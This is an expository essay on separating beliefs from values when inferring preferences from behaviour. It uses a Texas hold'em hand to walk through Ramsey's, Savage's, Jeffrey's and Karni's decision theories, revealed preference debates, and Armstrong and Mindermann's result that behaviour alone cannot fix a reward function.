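# Telling beliefs from values when information is hidden: inferring preferences from behaviour

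## A poker hand that shows the problem

Preference inference means using the behaviour of a person or other agent to work out what they want. Economists do it when they use purchases to estimate how much buyers care about price. Machine-learning researchers do it when they train a program on examples of human behaviour instead of writing its goal by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

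A choice under uncertainty depends on the agent's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to states of the world or to outcomes of its actions, and on its values, meaning what it wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view, which some dispute, is that the two together completely determine what an agent chooses. The observer, a person or program, sees only the choice, so it is hard to tell which beliefs and values produced it. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and mind it a little, or think rain unlikely and hate getting wet.

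### The hand

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, published an example of the difficulty and credited it to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are the last two players left in a hand of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two private cards and everyone shares five face-up cards. Whoever makes the best five-card hand from those seven wins the pot, the chips that the players have bet. Alice has four tens. Only a straight flush (five consecutive cards of one suit) would beat her, and Bob can have one only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has bet confidently throughout.

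Bob has just raised the bet, and Alice has too little money to raise again, so she can only call or fold. If she calls, she matches his bet, both players show their cards (the showdown), and the player with the better hand wins the pot. If she folds, Bob wins the pot at once, and she keeps the money she would have needed to call.

Alice might think Bob is very unlikely to hold the two cards he needs, or she might take his confidence seriously and conclude that he probably has them. The obvious guess is that she wants money, but she may be more interested in taking Bob home and think that winning the hand will put him in a receptive mood. In that case she wants to lose as much as she can on this hand.

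| | Alice believes she has the better hand | Alice believes Bob has the straight flush |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants to win money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants to lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

In the bottom row, Alice wants to lose. If she expects to have the better hand, she folds, because calling would win her the pot. If she expects Bob to have the straight flush, she calls, because losing a showdown costs her more than folding.

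So an observer who sees Alice call learns that she either expects to win and wants to win, or expects to lose and wants to lose. If she folds, she either expects to lose and wants to win, or expects to win and wants to lose. Beliefs and values are confounded in this hand because two different pairs of them explain each action equally well.

### One inequality, several unknowns

Decision theory writes an agent's values as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the agent wants it. Let p be the probability Alice assigns to having the better hand. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Alice calls when

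p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose) > u(fold)

and folds when the inequality points the other way. The observer knows none of the four quantities in it. Watching Alice act once supplies the direction of the inequality and nothing else.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a call costs 50. From this point, Alice gains 100 if she calls and wins, loses 50 if she calls and loses, and stays at zero if she folds. If she wants to maximize her expected chips, she calls when 100p − 50(1 − p) > 0, where p is the probability she assigns to winning. This means she calls when p is above one third. If she wants to lose chips, she calls when p is below one third. A call is therefore compatible with almost any belief if the observer can choose which aim to attribute to her.

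Motives between these extremes make the inference harder still. Suppose Alice likes money but also enjoys seeing Bob take the pot, whether she folds or loses the hand, as much as she would enjoy v extra chips. If v is below 100, she calls only when p exceeds 50/(150 − v). This threshold is one third when v = 0, as before, and two thirds when v = 75. Alice therefore folds if she cares only about money and puts her chance of winning at 30 per cent, but she also folds if v = 75 and she puts it at 60 per cent.

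An observer who sees Alice call can rule out some preferences. If she preferred folding to either result of a showdown, no belief could have led her to call. But this rules out little, and both of the motives Armstrong describes remain possible.

Some of the ambiguity in the inequality is harmless because utility has no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person whose utilities for holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 describe that person equally well, since each is four times the old number plus one. The same change turns Alice's 100, −50 and 0 into 401, −199 and 1, and she still calls exactly when p is above one third. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because it leaves the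 order of the agent's preferences unchanged. But the multiplier has to be positive. Multiplying by minus one turns an Alice who wants money into one who wants to lose it, which is a real difference in preferences.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines two explanations as observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution for everything an observer could record. A quantity is then identifiable if all equivalent explanations agree on its value. In the poker hand, neither Alice's belief nor her aim is identifiable from her action, but whether the two match is. A call means that she wants the result she expects, and a fold means that she does not.

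The economist Charles Manski found the same pattern in the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two motives (own gain, or a strong form of fairness) with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With 12 dollars to divide, the three selfish types offer 3, 6 and 6 dollars, and the three fair-minded types offer 6, 6 and 8. Four of the six types offer half, so an observer cannot infer the motive from an even offer, but could identify the type from an offer of 3 or 8 dollars. How badly beliefs and values are confounded thus depends on which action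 the agent takes and which combinations of motive and belief the observer considers.

### What Alice cannot see, and what the observer cannot see

Poker is a game of imperfect information, one in which someone must act without knowing a relevant fact. Alice does not know Bob's two cards. She can see seven of the 52 cards, so Bob could hold any of the 990 possible pairs from the remaining 45. Exactly one of these pairs beats her. Game theorists use the term "information set" for the positions that a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn. Alice's information set contains one position for each of the 990 pairs.

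A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Alice would like to call against 989 of Bob's possible hands and fold against the last, or do the reverse if she wants to lose. She cannot follow either policy, because her policy must treat every position in an information set alike. She therefore has to weigh the positions she cannot distinguish by how likely she believes each one is. If Bob's cards were face up, she would have nothing to weigh, and calling against a straight flush would be strong evidence that she wanted to lose.

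Observers can also lack information that Alice has. Someone standing behind Bob's chair may know his cards and not hers. To that person, a fold could mean that Alice had a poor hand, a possibility that does not appear in the table. Rawat and Rust describe a related effect in economic data, where an agent who always chooses the same action given the same information can look random to an observer who sees only part of that information. If Alice calls with four tens and folds with a pair of twos, an observer who sees only the shared cards and the bets will see her sometimes call and sometimes fold in what looks like the same situation. Observers can also misjudge Alice when they know more than she does. A television viewer who sees both hands can easily forget that Alice does not, and mistake an unlucky call for a reckless one.

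An observer who sees Alice's cards still does not know how she interprets Bob's behaviour. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, one of Armstrong's follow-ups, describes her estimate of her chances as a weighted average of two numbers. One comes from the cards alone and treats Bob's hand as random, and the other comes from his behaviour. The observer does not know the weights, or whether Bob's confidence raises or lowers the second number. Alice may take his confidence as a sign of strength, or she may think he is a good bluffer and be reassured by it.

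The example has a weakness. If Bob's hand were random, Alice would lose once in 990 times. To fold for the sake of money at the stakes above, she must put the chance that Bob has the straight flush above two thirds. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she would have to think Bob's behaviour nearly 2,000 times as likely if he has the straight flush as if he doesn't. Few players would go so far. An observer who assumed that Alice reasons this way could fairly read a fold as a hint that she wanted to lose, and the example would be more evenly balanced if her hand were middling. But the fold is a hint only under that assumption about how Alice forms her beliefs. Economists often make a similar assumption, that people's expectations are correct, and Manski complains that they have enormous difficulty defending it.

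### Why more play may not settle it

Watching Alice for longer would solve the problem if it were caused by random error. Suppose she means to call but misreads the table one time in twenty. A single fold could mislead the observer, but over a hundred repetitions of the hand the observer would see clearly that she tends to call, without learning why.

Alice's mistakes don't help either. A common model of noisy choice makes mistakes rarer as the gap in expected utility between the options grows, so their frequency is some evidence of the gap's size. Suppose Alice wants money and puts her chance of winning at one half. At the stakes above, calling gains her an average of 25 chips compared with folding. If she instead wants to lose money and puts her chance of winning at one sixth, calling loses her an average of 25 chips, and she prefers it to folding by the same margin. She would call equally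 often and make mistakes equally often in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching for longer.

Treating all unexplained behaviour as noise can mislead an observer about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and they count false beliefs among the causes. If Alice wants money but always overrates Bob's confidence, she will keep making the same mistake of folding too often. An observer who expects her errors to cancel out will gradually conclude that she likes losing.

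Changing the situation is more promising than repeating it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent choosing between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. If the agent's utility is known, the experimenter can vary the probability of the hidden variable and see where the agent switches treatments, which shows how effective the agent thinks each treatment is. In the poker example, the experimenter can vary the price of a call while keeping the pot at 100 chips. If Alice is known to want money, and she calls at any price below 100 and folds at any price above it, she must think her chance of winning is one half.

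The trick can even reveal Alice's aim, as long as her belief doesn't change with the price. If she held the same belief but wanted to lose, she would call only when the price was above 100 chips. But Bob sets the price, so Alice can learn something about his hand from his bet. Suppose she wants money and thinks he bets small when he is strong and large when he is bluffing. She puts her chances of winning at 20 per cent when he asks for 50 chips and at 80 per cent when he asks for 200. She then folds to the small bet and calls the large one, just as she would if she wanted to lose. The extra observations rule out the possibility that she wants money and has a fixed belief, but she could still want money if her belief depends on the size of the bet.

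Armstrong makes the same point about extra options. If Alice could also raise, three actions would separate the four original pairs better than two do, but the observer would also have to consider her beliefs about how Bob responds to a raise. Her possible motives could also include avoiding risk or wanting some mixture of Bob and money. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a general model of choice over time, where an agent has a reward for each action in each situation and a belief about which situation will follow. With ten situations and two actions, a complete record of the agent's policy supplies 10 numbers, but the model has 211 unknowns. Doubling the number of situations gives 20 numbers and 821 unknowns. More data of this kind therefore widens the gap between numbers and unknowns unless some assumption restricts the beliefs or the rewards.

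Evidence from the rest of the evening is ambiguous too. Alice may have played hard for money in earlier hands because she thought Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. She may leave with Bob afterwards as consolation for the money she lost. *Figuring out what Alice wants* grants that her wider behaviour would normally reveal what she wants, such as how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. The glimpse is the clearest evidence of these, because it replaces her unknown p with a certainty that the observer can share. But Armstrong argues that people interpret such signs using many shared assumptions about humans, and that without those assumptions an Alice who wants love could act in every situation just like one who wants money. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result of this kind for agents who may be irrational.

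### Asking Alice

If the observer asks Alice why she lost, her answer may be unreliable, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about poker and sexual attraction. If she admits that she lost on purpose to please Bob, she may spoil the effect. If she explains honestly how she judged his hand, she gives future opponents information they can use. She might tell the truth anyway, or tell it expecting nobody to believe her.

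Her words are therefore another action that depends on what she wants and what she expects to happen as a result. Some circumstances favour honesty. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* contrasts a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer with a worker in an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. Most people would trust the first speaker more, and would probably be right, but they would be relying on what they already know about why people lie.

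## When a rational agent's choices reveal both beliefs and values

Suppose that Alice is perfectly rational and that an observer can offer her any bet, instead of watching her call or fold. Decision theorists have shown that, given certain assumptions about her, her choices would then determine both her probabilities and her utilities. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched the first result of this kind in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability".

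Alice's bets confound her beliefs with her values, just as her calls and folds do. Ramsey's solution was to find one proposition whose probability the observer can establish without knowing the size of any utility.

### Ramsey's method

The proposition has to be what Ramsey called ethically neutral, meaning that two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good to the person. The result of a coin toss in another room is probably ethically neutral for Alice, but the result of her favourite team's match is not.

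The observer then checks that she believes the proposition to degree one half. Take two prizes that she does not value equally, such as 100 chips and nothing. Offer her a choice between "100 chips if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, 100 chips if tails". If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the bet that pays on heads. If she is indifferent, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* put the test in modern notation. Write h for her probability of heads, and a and b for the utilities of the two prizes. Indifference means that

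h·a + (1 − h)·b = h·b + (1 − h)·a

which rearranges to (2h − 1)(a − b) = 0. Since a and b differ, h must be one half. The observer does not need to know either utility, only that they are unequal.

The observer can now use the coin to measure Alice's utilities. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the observer can give "nothing" a utility of 0 and 100 chips a utility of 1. The observer then finds the number of chips that Alice considers exactly as good as a toss for 100 chips or nothing. If it is 40, then 40 chips have a utility of one half. If she considers 15 chips as good as a toss for 40 or nothing, then 15 chips have a utility of one quarter. The observer can keep halving the intervals for as long as Alice is willing to continue. By Ramsey's general rule, if she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then A is better than B by exactly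 as much as C is better than D.

The last step uses these utilities to measure her other beliefs. Suppose Alice finds 15 chips for certain as good as a bet that pays 100 chips if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Her probability of rain is then

[u(15) − u(0)] / [u(100) − u(0)] = 1/4

An observer who had skipped the coin and assumed that 15 chips are worth 15 per cent as much as 100 chips would have put the agent's probability of rain at 15 per cent.

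This calculation assumes that 100 chips are worth as much to Alice in the rain as in the sun. Ramsey did not need this assumption because the prizes in his theory are whole possible worlds. "A hundred chips and rain" is one prize and "a hundred chips and sunshine" is another, so the value of each prize already includes any effect of rain on the value of money. Nobody can actually hand out possible worlds, so Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the power of the Almighty, who could also persuade the subject of that power. An ordinary observer can offer only chips, and must assume something about how much they are worth to Alice in each world. Even calling the coin toss ethically neutral is a small assumption about what Alice cares about.

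### Savage's states and prizes

The statistician Leonard Savage proved a result of this kind in full in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory became far better known than Ramsey's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be because Ramsey gave neither a complete proof nor much detail about how one would go. Savage recovers all of the agent's probabilities from how she ranks bets, without starting from a proposition whose probability is known.

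The theory separates states from outcomes. States are features of the world that the agent has beliefs about but cannot control. Outcomes are what she wants or wants to avoid. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, calling Bob's bet is the act "gain 100 chips if Bob lacks the straight flush, lose 50 if he has it". Savage uses choices between acts to define comparative belief. Alice thinks one event is more likely than another if she would rather receive a good prize when the first happens than when the second does.

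Savage places six conditions on her preferences. These include being able to rank all acts consistently. When two acts give the same outcome in some state, that state must not affect her choice between them (the sure-thing principle). She must prefer some acts to others, since an observer could learn nothing from the choices of someone indifferent to everything. The states must also be finely divisible, which the observer can arrange by tossing a coin as many times as necessary.

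The other two conditions concern the value of prizes across states. The first, called state neutrality, requires that learning which state is actual does not change her ranking of outcomes. If Alice prefers 100 chips to 50, she must still prefer them on learning that Bob has the straight flush. The second requires that the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. If she would rather bet on Bob's bluffing than on rain when the prize is 100 chips, she must also prefer that bet when the prize is a bottle of whisky. Without this condition, her choice might reflect a special connection between the prize and the event.

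Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet all six conditions, they fit expected-utility maximization with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Each condition can be hard to satisfy. State neutrality fails for someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend, because lemonade is better on a hot day. The usual fix is to describe the outcomes more fully, as "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather". But Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. The same problem arises in poker. If "losing to a straight flush" is a separate outcome, Alice has to form a preference about an act that makes her lose to a straight flush when Bob does not hold one.

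The sure-thing principle has a similar problem, and many people break it. In an example that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and 2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. In each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under either option, so by the sure-thing principle they should make no difference. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money fits both choices. The observer can keep the principle by counting "nothing, when I could have had 2,400 for certain" as a separate and worse outcome, but this again produces acts that make no sense.

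Savage's method also requires some of the information it is meant to supply. The sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the agent thinks her acts do not affect which state is actual. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. The observer must choose other states, such as how the smoker's body reacts to tobacco. To do so, the observer must already know some of the smoker's beliefs, namely which events she regards as independent of her decision.

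### Known odds

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler construction in 1963. They use a finite list of states, and their outcomes are lotteries with known odds, such as spins of a roulette wheel. The wheel serves the same purpose as Ramsey's coin. By offering different spins in a given state, the observer can measure how strongly the prizes in that state affect Alice's choices.

Suppose the prospect of 100 chips if it rains contributes 30 units to the value of an act for Alice, and 100 chips if it stays dry contributes 70. Each contribution is a probability multiplied by a utility, and the observer cannot yet tell how much is due to each. Anscombe and Aumann add the assumption that Alice's preferences over lotteries are the same in every state. Her utilities in different states can then differ only in zero point and scale. If the observer also treats the scale as the same,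 so that 100 chips are worth the same whether or not it rains, the whole difference between 30 and 70 must come from her beliefs, and her probability of rain is 30 per cent.

### The same choices with different odds

The last step can fail to separate beliefs from values, because we would see the same 30 and 70 if Alice thought rain and dry weather equally likely but cared less about money when it rained.

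Let p(s) be her probability for state s, and u(s, x) the utility of outcome x in that state. The expected utility of an act is the sum of p(s)·u(s, x) over all states, where x is whatever the act delivers in s. Take any other set of probabilities q that gives no state a probability of zero. Then

Σ p(s)·u(s, x) = Σ q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·u(s, x)

because each q(s) cancels. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the same act for an agent who believes q and whose utilities in each state are p(s)/q(s) times the original ones. This holds for every act, so the two agents rank all acts identically.

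In Alice's hand, the two states are that Bob lacks the straight flush and that he has it. One possible Alice gives each state a probability of 0.5 and values every chip equally. Another gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The second Alice will choose like the first if we multiply her utilities by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the state where Bob lacks the straight flush, and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in the state where he has it.

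| | Bob lacks the straight flush | Bob has the straight flush | Expected utility of calling for 50 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds Alice | Probability 0.5, chip worth 1 | Probability 0.5, chip worth 1 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| Confident Alice | Probability 0.8, chip worth 0.625 | Probability 0.2, chip worth 2.5 | 0.8 × 62.5 − 0.2 × 125 = 25 |

The confident Alice values a chip four times as much if Bob has the straight flush. Perhaps Bob would want to celebrate such a good hand at an expensive restaurant, and she would like to be able to pay her share.

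This undermines the experiment with the price of a call, in which an Alice who wanted money and called only at prices below 100 seemed to put her chance of winning at one half. The confident Alice also wants money and puts her chance of winning at 80 per cent, yet she too calls only at prices below 100, because that is when 0.8 × 62.5 exceeds 0.2 × 2.5 × price. To infer her beliefs from her calls, the observer has to know both that she wants money and that she wants it equally badly whichever hand Bob holds.

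The multipliers are always positive, so the rescaling cannot turn a taste for chips into a distaste for them. If the observer offers Alice free chips that she collects only if Bob has the straight flush, and she accepts, then she wants more chips in that state. A wide enough range of bets could therefore show whether she wants to win or lose, which a single call or fold could not. The bets would have to be with Bob, because losing money to a bystander would not improve Bob's mood.

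Bets reveal less about how good or bad a state is as a whole. Adding a fixed amount to all of Alice's utilities in one state changes the value of every act equally, so we cannot tell from her bets whether she would be miserable whatever she did if Bob had the straight flush. We also cannot always tell whether she considers a state impossible. If she is indifferent between all the acts that differ only in that state, she may have ruled it out, or she may not care what she receives in it. For example, someone with no heirs and no interest in posterity might be quite sure of dying but refuse to pay a penny for a bet that pays out only after their death.

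No bet on Bob's hand will distinguish the two Alices as long as they keep their beliefs, but someone with better information should act differently for each. Suppose a friend knows that the true chance of winning is one half and offers to play the hand. For the even-odds Alice, the friend should call at any price below 100. The confident Alice overestimates her chance of winning. She values a win at 62.5 and each chip lost at −2.5, so at even odds the friend should call for her only if the price is below 25. A friend who has learned only from Alice's choices doesn't know which rule to follow. This problem arises even when Alice makes no errors of reasoning, and it is harder with people who may be irrational.

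### What counts as a constant prize

Savage's conditions don't exclude the confident Alice, although they are meant to stop the value of prizes from varying with the state. They make her ranking of prizes the same in every state, but let the strength of her preferences vary. She prefers more chips to fewer in both states, as state neutrality demands. If every prize is worth four times as much to her when Bob has the straight flush, changing the prize never changes which event she would rather bet on.

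The economist Edi Karni has made this point for decades. Karni (2008) explains in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that the unique probability in Savage's theorem depends on a convention that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this, and no choice could refute it. Without this convention, infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. Even if Alice's beliefs are probabilities and her choices obey all of Savage's axioms, we cannot test whether Savage's probabilities are her beliefs. Schemes that pay people to report their probabilities need a similar assumption, that the money has the same utility in every state.

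Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the convention can be ambiguous even for someone who accepts it. Their example uses two currencies, with the exchange rate as the uncertain state. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen. Suppose an observer who treats every dollar as equally valuable to Alice can explain her choices by a belief that the two rates are equally likely. A yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar in one state and 1/150 in the other, so an observer who treats every yen as equally valuable will explain the same choices by a probability of 0.6 for the first rate and 0.4 for the second. Both observers have followed the convention and found unique probabilities, but they disagree because a constant sum in one currency is a varying sum in the other. Schervish and colleagues concluded that the probabilities are unique only once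 someone has decided which prizes count as constant, and that several such decisions are often reasonable.

They also proved that a richer set of preferences would reveal both beliefs and values. The agent has to rank hypothetical acts in which a random device with known odds selects both the prize and the state. For Alice, the device would be a wheel that decided both how many chips she received and whether Bob had the straight flush. Her choice between a half chance of an extra chip in one state and a half chance of an extra chip in the other would show in which state a chip is worth more to her. No such wheel exists, because like Ramsey's Almighty it would have to control the facts she is uncertain about. Alice can therefore only say what she would choose, and an observer who relies on what she says is using more than her behaviour.

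Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derive both probabilities and utilities without restricting how preferences in one state relate to preferences in another. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, they stay closer to Savage. They accept that the probabilities are not unique when utility depends on events, but offer economic reasons for calling one of them the agent's "subjective probability". Such reasons can justify a definition, but the agent's behaviour is the same whichever definition the economist adopts.

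In a later theory, Karni tries to get the answer from real choices by allowing the agent to influence the uncertain event. For example, a person may take a cholesterol test, then choose a diet and an insurance policy, knowing that the diet affects the chance of a heart attack. Karni looks for a "constant utility bet", a policy whose payments exactly make up for the direct effect of good or bad health. Someone with such a policy would be equally well off whatever happened to their health, so a worrying test result should not change how they weigh one diet against another. If the observer can find such a policy, it provides the fixed standard of value that Savage had to stipulate, and the probabilities are then unique under Karni's axioms. These axioms include the substantive assumption that how strongly a person prefers one payment to another in a given state of health does not depend on the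 diet or the test result. The method also requires actions that affect the uncertain event, and Alice has none because nothing she does can change Bob's cards.

The insurance example also shows why the distinction matters in practice. An insurer may describe a customer's present preferences perfectly but be wrong about the probabilities and utilities behind them. Karni warns that when new information requires a change to the policy, the insurer may then mispredict the customer's new preferences. It may offer terms that the customer gladly accepts but that no longer give them a reason to take the precautions the insurer relies on.

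### Jeffrey and Bolker

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different theory in 1965, which avoids the smoker's difficulty and the nonsensical acts. Jeffrey does not separate states, acts and outcomes. They are all propositions, and an agent can have both a degree of belief in a proposition and a degree of desire for it. The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true:

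Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ)·P(Aᵢ | A)

Because the probabilities are conditional on A, the smoker can simply think that quitting makes a long life more likely.

Jeffrey's theory includes a test for equal probability. It applies when Alice finds two incompatible propositions equally desirable and prefers a third that is incompatible with both. If she is indifferent between "the first or the third" and "the second or the third", she must think the first two equally likely. Otherwise she would prefer to combine the third with the less likely one, which gives her a better chance of the good result. An axiom called impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted "is there because we need it", guarantees that the answer does not depend on which third proposition the observer uses.

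The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem, but its conclusion is weaker than Savage's, because even an agent who meets every condition may fit many probability functions. We can set the scale so that the average desirability of everything that might be true is 0. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that Bob lacks the straight flush (desirability 1) and that he has it (desirability −1), and that nothing she considers possible is better than 1 or worse than −1. We can then multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + 0.6 × its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the desirabilities become 0.625 and −2.5, and the average is still 0. With these new numbers Alice is more optimistic and more averse to bad results, but she ranks all propositions exactly as before.

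The trick works only if desirability is bounded. If it were unbounded, the factor would be negative for some propositions, and the probabilities would be unique. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that two probability functions on an infinite set of propositions must be identical if they rank the propositions in the same order of likelihood. So when preferences are compatible with several probability functions, they leave open not just the exact probabilities but also, in some cases, which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely. In the example, one Alice thinks a straight flush is as likely as not, and the other thinks it is a quarter as likely as the alternative.

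### Whether anything is missing

All these rescaled agents make the same choices, so one could respond that nothing is left to discover. Revealed preference theory grew from a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of unobservable quantities such as utility. On the strongest version of the theory, attributing a preference to someone only describes a pattern in their choices.

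The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued against this view for many years. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that the view's defenders rightly want economics to be testable, but wrongly conclude that economists must avoid all reference to subjective states. The central objection is that a choice reveals a preference only given the chooser's beliefs. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later food choices badly.

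The objection is more pressing in games, because a player rarely chooses between outcomes. When Alice calls, she cannot choose whether she wins the showdown. Her preference for one result over the other is therefore not a pattern in her choices, but any analysis of the hand must include it.

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice. To prefer falafel to kebab would then mean choosing falafel in circumstances that include believing it is falafel. Critics answer that this brings back the mental states the theory was supposed to remove. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, partly accepts this. She argues that economists need only a "limited mentalism", which uses the agent's beliefs to describe the options but still treats preferences as patterns of choice among them. On this account, Sam chose the option "eat what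 seems to be avocado cream".

On this account, an option's description should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Beck objects that the obvious reason such a feature changes her choice is that she cares about it. An observer who lists the features that matter to Alice has therefore already started to describe her motives. The objection has force, although Thoma could answer that an observer can find out by experiment which features change Alice's choices, without a theory of why they do.

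Thoma's position may well be enough for an economist who wants to predict which bets Alice will accept, since the Alice who thinks the odds are even and the Alice who is confident of winning accept the same ones. It does not help a friend who has better information and wants to play Alice's hand for her, because the friend has to know whether Alice calls because she expects to win or because she would not much mind losing. Beck notes that an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from her behaviour only if the observer already knows her preferences. Savage's observer avoids this problem by assuming that a chip is always worth the same to Alice.

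## What behaviour alone cannot settle

So far Alice has been rational, or at worst careless. An observer who could offer a rational Alice any bet would learn whether she wants to gain or lose chips, though perhaps not how likely she thinks a straight flush is. But real people also make systematic mistakes. Once the observer allows that any choice might be a mistake, he cannot tell from Alice's behaviour even whether she wants to gain or lose chips.

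### Any reward fits any policy

Machine-learning researchers write an agent's values as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add a planner, the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

p(R) = π

The planner p represents all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. The observer has to infer both p and the reward function R from the policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if applying p to R gives exactly π.

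Here the observer knows the environment and Alice's whole policy, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching her. The policy covers what she would do with every hand at every price, how she would respond if Bob flirted, and what she would say if a friend asked what she was up to. The observer can already predict her perfectly, so more data on her behaviour would add nothing.

Even so, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Alice's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce it for any reward function.

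A small example shows how little the observer learns about Alice's aim from her behaviour. Suppose she can hold a strong, middling or weak hand, and can call or fold with each, which makes eight possible policies. Suppose also that she wants either to win money or to lose it. A planner specifies a policy for each aim, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 planners and 128 pairs of planner and aim. If the observer learns that Alice calls with strong and middling hands and folds weak ones, only 16 pairs remain possible. She wants to win money in eight of them and to lose it in the other eight.

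Reasoning with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. To work out how likely the policy is for an Alice with a given reward function, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p)

Alice's behaviour does not determine P(p), the probability the observer gives each planner before seeing her play. Suppose there are only two candidates, a rational planner and a contrary one that always does the opposite of what would serve Alice's aim. The observer starts out thinking that the two aims are equally likely and that the rational planner is 90 per cent likely. If Alice then plays just as a rational money-lover would, the observer should be 90 per cent sure that she wants money. An observer who initially thought the rational planner 50 per cent likely should stay 50 per cent sure that she wants money, however long she plays.

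Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward function. One is that rewards can be rescaled without changing the behaviour, which is harmless. The other is that a single environment reveals only some of a rational agent's preferences, which an observer can often solve by watching the agent in several environments. That solution does not work here, because the planner may go wrong differently in every environment.

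Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise. The comparison fits well if "Alice's reward function" means what would be good for her, but less well if it means a fact about her psychology, because she could then have a definite aim that her behaviour does not reveal.

### What a wrong guess can cost

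Suppose a friend takes over Alice's hand and wants to serve her aim, but has no idea what it is. Regret measures the damage. It is the gap between the best expected total reward that any policy could earn and the reward that the friend's policy π earns:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Whatever the friend does, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof compares a reward function with its exact opposite. If "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under the original, and the friend's policy earns x, then the regret is best − x under the original and x − worst under its opposite. These add up to best − worst, so at least one is half of that or more. Choosing the reward function with the widest gap between best and worst gives the bound.

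In the poker hand, suppose the true chance of winning is one half, so calling gains 25 chips on average and folding gains nothing. If the friend calls, the regret is zero if Alice wants money and 25 if she wants to lose it. If the friend tosses a coin to decide, the regret is 12.5 either way. No policy does better in the worst case.

Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the bound in 2017 for an agent that receives a corrupted reward signal. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little new in applying it to preferences, and considered the work on simplicity the main contribution. The bound also describes only the worst case. A friend who knows nothing about Alice's planner cannot rule out a very bad result, but the bound does not show how likely one is.

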